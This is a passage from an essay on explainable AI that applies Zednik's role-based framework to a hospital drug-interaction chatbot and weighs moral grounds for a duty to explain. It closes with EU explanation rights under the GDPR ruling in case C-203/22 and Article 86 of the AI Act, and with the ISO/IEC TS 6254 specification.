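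Zednik concludes that many people need to "look out" at the environment where a system learned and the one where people use it, rather than look inside the system.

*How* questions do require looking inside the system. Zednik describes a study by Dieuwke Hupkes and colleagues of networks that read sums such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) from left to right. A network could solve the innermost brackets first, or it could keep a running total and flip the signs as it went. After reading the 3, it should hold the value −1 if it uses the first method and 5 − 2 + 3 = 6 if it uses the second. The researchers trained a second network to read such values from the first one's internal activity, and the readings fitted the running total better.

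An engineer can't tell from this what to change. For that, Zednik prefers work by David Bau and colleagues on a network that draws pictures of churches. They found the units that respond to trees, and switching them off removed the trees without spoiling the rest of the picture.

*Where* questions are about hardware. After a fatal crash, investigators may need to know which chip in a self-driving car holds the data from its last moments. Customers may care which country a company stores their data in, because that determines which privacy laws apply.

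Zednik matches operators with *what* questions and creators with *how* and *where* questions. He matches executors, data-subjects and decision-subjects mostly with *why* questions. He is inconsistent about examiners, who ask *why* questions in the body of his paper and *how* questions in its conclusion. Each type seems right for a different kind of investigation. An auditor can look for discrimination by comparing applicants who differ only in their place of birth, while someone investigating a crash may have to reconstruct what the software did.

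An attribution map, which describes *what* the system does, can also be useful to more than one group. A creator can use it to find inputs that the system could ignore, and an operator can use it to trace a mistake. If the estimated risk looks absurdly high, a wrongly formatted date of birth with a high attribution score is a more likely cause than a misspelled surname with a low one.

### The same roles around a medical chatbot

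Here is how the framework might apply to a hospital that gives its staff a chatbot for questions about drug interactions.

| Role | Question | Explanation that would help | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator: a nurse who types the question | What should I enter, and what will I get back? | Instructions with examples, such as naming every drug the patient takes | The model may answer the same question differently on another day |
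| Executor: the doctor who prescribes | Why should I expect this answer to match what the drugs do? | Error rates for this kind of drug and a link to the reference entry | Few tests cover new drugs, and the link may not support the answer |
| Decision-subject: the patient | Why did the doctor choose this treatment for me? | The medical reasons, and the part the chatbot played | She may not know that anyone used a chatbot |
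| Data-subject: someone whose posts or records were in the training text | Which of my data did the company use, and where is it? | A way to search the training data | Companies often keep that data secret |
| Creator: the company's engineers | How does the model arrive at its mistakes? | Internal traces, with experiments that change the parts they identify | A trace covers one token and leaves much of the computation out |
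| Examiner: a regulator or the hospital's auditor | Why does it fail, and how? | Tests with altered questions on a fixed version of the model | Auditors often lack access to the parameters, and the company may replace the version |

Most XAI methods belong in the creator's row. The explanations in the doctor's row depend on ordinary testing, which a hospital can do without access to the model's parameters. Such testing also takes much less work than tracing how the model produced a hundred tokens.

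Looking out is harder with a language model than with a loan program. The bank's program learned from loans and makes estimates about loans, whereas a chatbot learned from text and the doctor is asking about drugs. Imagine that a new antiviral interacts with a common heart drug, but most web pages that mention both contain no warning. A model that answers "no interaction" would match the pages but be wrong about the drugs. In Zednik's terms, f′ could be either the pattern in the text or the way the drugs behave, and an explanation that shows a good match with the text may reassure the doctor about the wrong one.

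So the doctor should compare the chatbot's answers with a drug reference, as Ceylan and colleagues did. Knowing when the training data ended would also help her guess where the answers will be poor.

### One person in several roles

In the bank, different people enter the data, make the decision and are affected by it. A patient at home who asks ChatGPT about Paxlovid and verapamil does all three. She types the question, decides whether to take the pills, and may have a drop in blood pressure if she does. She is also a data-subject if the company trains on her conversations, and an examiner if she checks the answer against the drug label.

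Zednik's framework can describe her, because one person can ask several of his questions. But it was useful in the bank partly because people in each role had some training and some colleagues. A bank employee who doesn't know what 0.794 means can ask a colleague. The patient has only the chatbot. When she types "Why did you say that?", she could be asking almost any of the questions in the table, and the model will reply with one fluent paragraph. A designer could instead offer separate options that don't require the model to write about itself, such as checking the answer against the label, seeing which pages the model received, or seeing how often the chatbot gets this kind of question wrong.

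People in the same role also differ in which explanations they can use. Zednik mentions that this depends on background knowledge and training but does not pursue the point. These differences matter a great deal with chatbots, because a pharmacist and a patient may ask the same question and get the same explanation.

The six roles also leave out scientists who use explanation methods to find hypotheses worth testing. Zednik discusses them in a later paper with Hannes Boelsen, *Scientific Exploration and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Such a scientist may not care how well the model works, so long as it captures something interesting about the world.

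### No fixed task

The bank built its program to estimate risk, so everyone agrees on what its output should match. Chatbots have no single purpose like this, because people ask them for recipes, computer code, consolation and medical advice. "These two drugs don't interact" is a dangerous answer to give a patient but a suitable line for a careless doctor in a play. A *why* question in Marr's sense is about whether behaviour is appropriate to its environment, so it has no answer until somebody has chosen a purpose.

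Even the *what* question can't be answered completely for a chatbot. The bank's program has three inputs, and a patient teller could list them in a table. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ possible inputs of ten tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list. A description of what a chatbot does therefore has to be a sample, and someone has to decide what goes into it.

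A designer can remove much of this difficulty by choosing a specific task. If the hospital restricts its chatbot to pairs of drugs and three possible answers (no known interaction, caution, do not combine), it can check those answers against a reference. This makes explicit what Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call a "contract". In exchange, the hospital gives up some of the flexibility that made the chatbot attractive.

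Companies that sell general-purpose models can't narrow the task like that, but they can publish how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. Outsiders can then compare the models' behavior with the document, although a principle such as being honest about uncertainty is much harder to test than a list of drug pairs.

### From a successful explanation to an owed one

Zednik calls his framework normative, and its norms are standards for a good explanation. In the abstract of the published version, he writes that answers should allow people "to perform their roles", so an explanation succeeds if it gives someone the knowledge their role requires. These standards don't establish whether designers, or anyone else, have a duty to provide that explanation.

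Zednik counts hackers as malicious operators and points out that a map of the most influential pixels could help them alter an image slightly and fool the system. That map is an excellent explanation for a hacker, but designers don't owe it to hackers.

The paper comes closest to a claim about duty in its conclusion. Zednik writes that lay people may not need to understand the processes behind vision, but that it is important for them to know why their loan applications fail. He gives no argument for this. He adds that society might accept some systems that only experts can explain, and rely on an expert witness in court to protect a person who cannot understand the explanation. If that is acceptable, the bank may be obliged to make an explanation available to someone competent, not necessarily to the applicant.

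To get from his framework to a duty, someone has to add a moral premise. For the patient at home, the argument could go like this:

1. She can decide safely about the two drugs only if she knows how far to rely on the chatbot's answer.
2. Whoever offers her the chatbot owes her what she needs to decide safely.
3. So they owe her that knowledge.

Zednik's framework helps determine what explanation would work for the patient, since it identifies the knowledge that goes with her role. The ethics of design is mostly about whether OpenAI has to give her that explanation. People can disagree about this even if they agree completely on what would work.

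### Premises that would create a duty

One possible premise is ownership, which Zednik touches on when he defends giving data- and decision-subjects answers to *why* questions but not to *how* questions. He argues that "my personal data belong to me", while the structures that process the data belong to the company. Ownership might support the claim of the bank customer mentioned earlier, who wants to know what the bank did with her records. It gives little support to the patient's claim, because her question about two drugs contains hardly any personal data. She is owed an explanation because the answer could hurt her, regardless of who owns the text.

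Preventing harm is a better premise for her case. Drug companies have to print warnings because people can't use a medicine safely without them, and a company offering medical answers is arguably in a similar position. But this premise supports explanations only as a means of preventing harm. If a pharmacist's review prevents more harm than an explanation does, the hospital owes patients the review. If an explanation makes people accept more wrong answers, as some did in the experiments, the hospital may have a reason to leave it out.

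Respect leads to a different conclusion. On one view, people who make decisions about others owe them due consideration, meaning proper sensitivity to their moral claims. When an opaque system drives the decision, nobody can tell whether those claims affected it. This argument applies well to a kidney queue or a loan, but poorly to the Paxlovid answer. The patient needed the truth about two drugs, and ChatGPT's answer didn't involve weighing her claims against anyone else's. Babic and colleagues would add that respect calls for a justification, which need not explain how the system works internally.

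In *Transparency as Design Publicity* (2021), Michele Loi, Andrea Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò start from the public justification of algorithms. They want to explain an algorithm as something people made for a purpose. A company would publish its system's goal, how far the system achieves it, and the evidence for that measurement. Outsiders could then argue about whether the goal is good and whether the system serves it well enough to justify using it.

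They criticize explanations that tell someone what would have changed the result. A bank could truthfully tell an applicant that she would have got the loan with €200 more income a month. She would learn what to do next, but not whether the bank set up the program to predict repayment or to find customers who will pay the most in fees, because both programs could lead to the same statement.

Design publicity suits chatbots well because it doesn't require explaining individual answers. A company could state that it trained its model partly on users' ratings, report how often the model's medical answers agree with doctors' answers, and describe how it chose the questions for that comparison. Disclosing the use of ratings would be especially informative, since people may rate a confident answer highly even when it is wrong. But a patient can know all this and still not know whether the answer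 she received is wrong, so she also needs something from the other rows of the table.

In *AI4People* (2018), Luciano Floridi and colleagues took four principles from medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and added a fifth, *explicability*. It combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for how it works). They argue that the other four principles depend on it. For example, people can't judge whether a system does good or harm if they don't understand what it does.

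On this view, explicability is valuable for what it enables, much as it is in the argument from harm. The view also helps with chatbots that nobody can fully explain, because designers can still offer accountability, and people can use that even without an explanation of how the model works. OpenAI can't say exactly why a model produced a particular sentence, but it can say who approved the release, who receives reports of errors and how quickly they respond.

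None of these premises can oblige a designer to give patients a complete and faithful account of how a large model wrote a hundred-token answer, because no company can currently do that. A company may instead owe the best explanation it can give, along with an honest statement of what is missing. Or, where the decision is serious enough, the hospital may owe people a system that somebody *can* explain, and should then use a reference checker instead. I expect most people would accept a partial explanation for a question about a headache, and would at least consider requiring an explainable system for a kidney transplant waiting list.

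### Explaining what surrounds the model

Designers may owe some explanations that have little to do with the model itself. In *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), Upol Ehsan and Mark Riedl argue that the old aim of opening the black box is becoming unrealistic for language models, especially when the explanation is for people who aren't AI experts. They recommend looking for explanations outside the box and around its edges, including where the system fits badly into people's work.

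For the hospital chatbot, this could mean showing a nurse what her colleagues did with similar answers. Suppose pharmacists overruled three of the last ten answers about new antivirals and left a short note each time. The nurse would learn where the chatbot tends to go wrong, and she could phone whoever wrote a note. The hospital can build this without help from the company that made the model.

It also has to build it early. If nobody records when staff overrule the chatbot, there will be no notes to show later. The same is true of other explanations in the table. A hospital that wants to report error rates for new drugs has to collect test questions about them. One that wants to tell patients what part a chatbot played has to record when doctors used it. So before the system goes into use, part of the design work is to decide who will ask which questions.

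But if ten tired nurses accepted the same false answer, a display of their choices would make it look well established. Colleagues' notes are more useful than the counts, because a reader can check the reasons in them.

### Explanation as rhetoric

A designer might satisfy every row of the table and still use explanations mainly to persuade. Sarkar and others suspect that this is true of many explanations of AI. Reijers (2026), in *Explainable AI as a Rhetorical Technology*, accepts that explainable AI is rhetoric but denies that this alone discredits it. Plato attacked rhetoric as misleading, while Aristotle replied that a city needs it, since courts, public ceremonies and assemblies all depend on persuasive speech. Reijers treats rhetoric as both a poison and a cure for political life, and thinks explanations of AI can be either.

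In his view, which of the two they are depends on whether they cultivate the civic virtues that belong to the setting. He discusses predictive policing, credit scoring and prediction markets, and warns of domination, conformism and political recalcitrance. In credit scoring, for example, even an accurate explanation could do damage. If a bank tells everyone exactly which habits raise their score, people may start to arrange their lives around the score, adopting even habits unrelated to whether they pay their debts.

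The question then becomes how explanations affect people over time, rather than what one person needs. If a chatbot ends every answer with a neat justification, its users may learn to stop asking questions, which would fit the finding that people wanted to ask fewer follow-up questions after an explanation. If it regularly points out the weakest part of its answer, they might learn to check what it tells them.

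Still, civic virtue is an awkward standard for a design team. It would have to be measured over years, and a company that wants to shape its customers' character deserves some suspicion. A false explanation could also make people more careful, but it would be strange to call it good for that reason. It seems safer to require that an explanation be true of the system, and then use Reijers' standard to choose among the true ones.

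### What European law requires

Some of these moral claims have become legal rights. When Zednik wrote in 2019, lawyers disagreed about whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contained a right to explanation. He suggested that it might require companies to use methods that answer *why* questions.

A dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract has since settled much of this. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile operator turned a customer away because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's credit standing insufficient. An Austrian court found that the firm had broken the GDPR by failing to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". Another court, which had to enforce this ruling, asked what the firm had to hand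 over.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the customer understand which of their personal data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because the customer couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer the extent to which different personal data would have changed the result.

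In Zednik's terms, such a statement describes f with the applicant's real income in place of the variable INCOME, but doesn't show that f follows f′. A customer could learn that a higher income would have got her the contract without finding out whether the score predicts who pays. Loi and colleagues also worry about this gap. The customer can at least use the information to challenge the decision, which is the purpose the Court of Justice of the European Union gives for providing it.

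Companies can't avoid the duty to explain just by calling the information a trade secret. They have to give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. This is close to Zednik's idea that an expert may sometimes examine a system on a person's behalf, and it counts against the idea that owning software entitles a company to decide what other people may know about it.

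The ruling concerns automated decisions about a person. The patient who asks about Paxlovid and verapamil has no right under it to an explanation of the answer, because nobody has decided anything about her. But an insurer that let a language model reject claims automatically would have to describe what it actually applied in reaching the decision, and the model's own justification for a rejection may describe something else. The insurer would do better to change one fact in the claim at a time, run the model repeatedly and report which changes altered the result.

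#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains a second right to explanation. The current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, gives it to someone who meets these conditions:

- A *deployer*, meaning a person or organisation that uses an AI system, has made a decision about them on the basis of the system's output.
- The system is a high-risk one from the list in Annex III of the Act, other than those for critical infrastructure.
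- The decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way.
- They consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. A hospital or bank could provide this without tracing the model's internal workings. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so the GDPR comes first for many automated decisions. Article 86 is more useful when a person made the decision and relied on a system's output.

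It isn't entirely clear when the right to an explanation under Article 86 starts to apply. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Under the amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the parts postponed. On the wording, then, the right has applied since August. But the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk are postponed until 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system in the legal sense, and so nothing to explain under Article 86, and a court may have to decide whether that is correct.

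The right applies to few conversations with chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the administration of justice among the fields in Annex III. The trade body Leaseurope notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, so Zednik's loan applicant would be covered. The patient at home would not be, because people can demand an explanation only from a system's deployer, and she is the only one using the chatbot. The definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, exclude anyone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes from being a deployer.

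A hospital that uses a chatbot professionally is a deployer, but that alone doesn't give its patients a right to an explanation. Annex III covers some medical uses, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency, and a patient whom such a system placed at the back of the queue might have a claim. Software that the EU regulates as a medical device usually counts as high-risk under a different list, Annex I, which Article 86 doesn't mention. So a patient could have a right to an explanation when software helps decide how long she waits, but not when other software helps choose her drug.

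General-purpose chatbots raise a further difficulty because the Act classifies many systems by their *intended purpose*, the use the provider intends. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT for credit scoring, so a bank that adapts it to score applicants changes its intended purpose and can take on a provider's legal duties under Article 25. That seems right, since the bank is then the designer who chose the task.

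Most of this concerns what deployers owe to the people they make decisions about. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions and to design the systems so that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. This is close to Zednik's matching of questions to roles, since it gives operators and executors what they need for their work. Article 13 has also been postponed, and will apply to Annex III systems from December 2027.

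#### A technical specification

Neither the judges nor the AI Act prescribes a method for producing explanations. ISO/IEC TS 6254, which two international standards bodies published in 2025, is more practical. It describes approaches to explaining AI systems and relates them to the aims of different stakeholders at different stages of a system's life. This is recognisably the same approach as Zednik's, and he contributed to the work. StandICT.eu's fellowship page, *Philosophical Contributions on TS6254*, lists him as an expert funded to contribute to it, with the aim of setting out conditions and best practices for explainability. The page describes his proposal, so it doesn't show that he wrote any particular passage.

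A hospital buying a chatbot could use the specification as a checklist and ask the seller which stakeholders it had considered and what each would receive. But the specification is voluntary, and following it doesn't by itself show that a company has complied with the AI Act. A seller could also follow it carefully and still decide that it doesn't need to satisfy patients.
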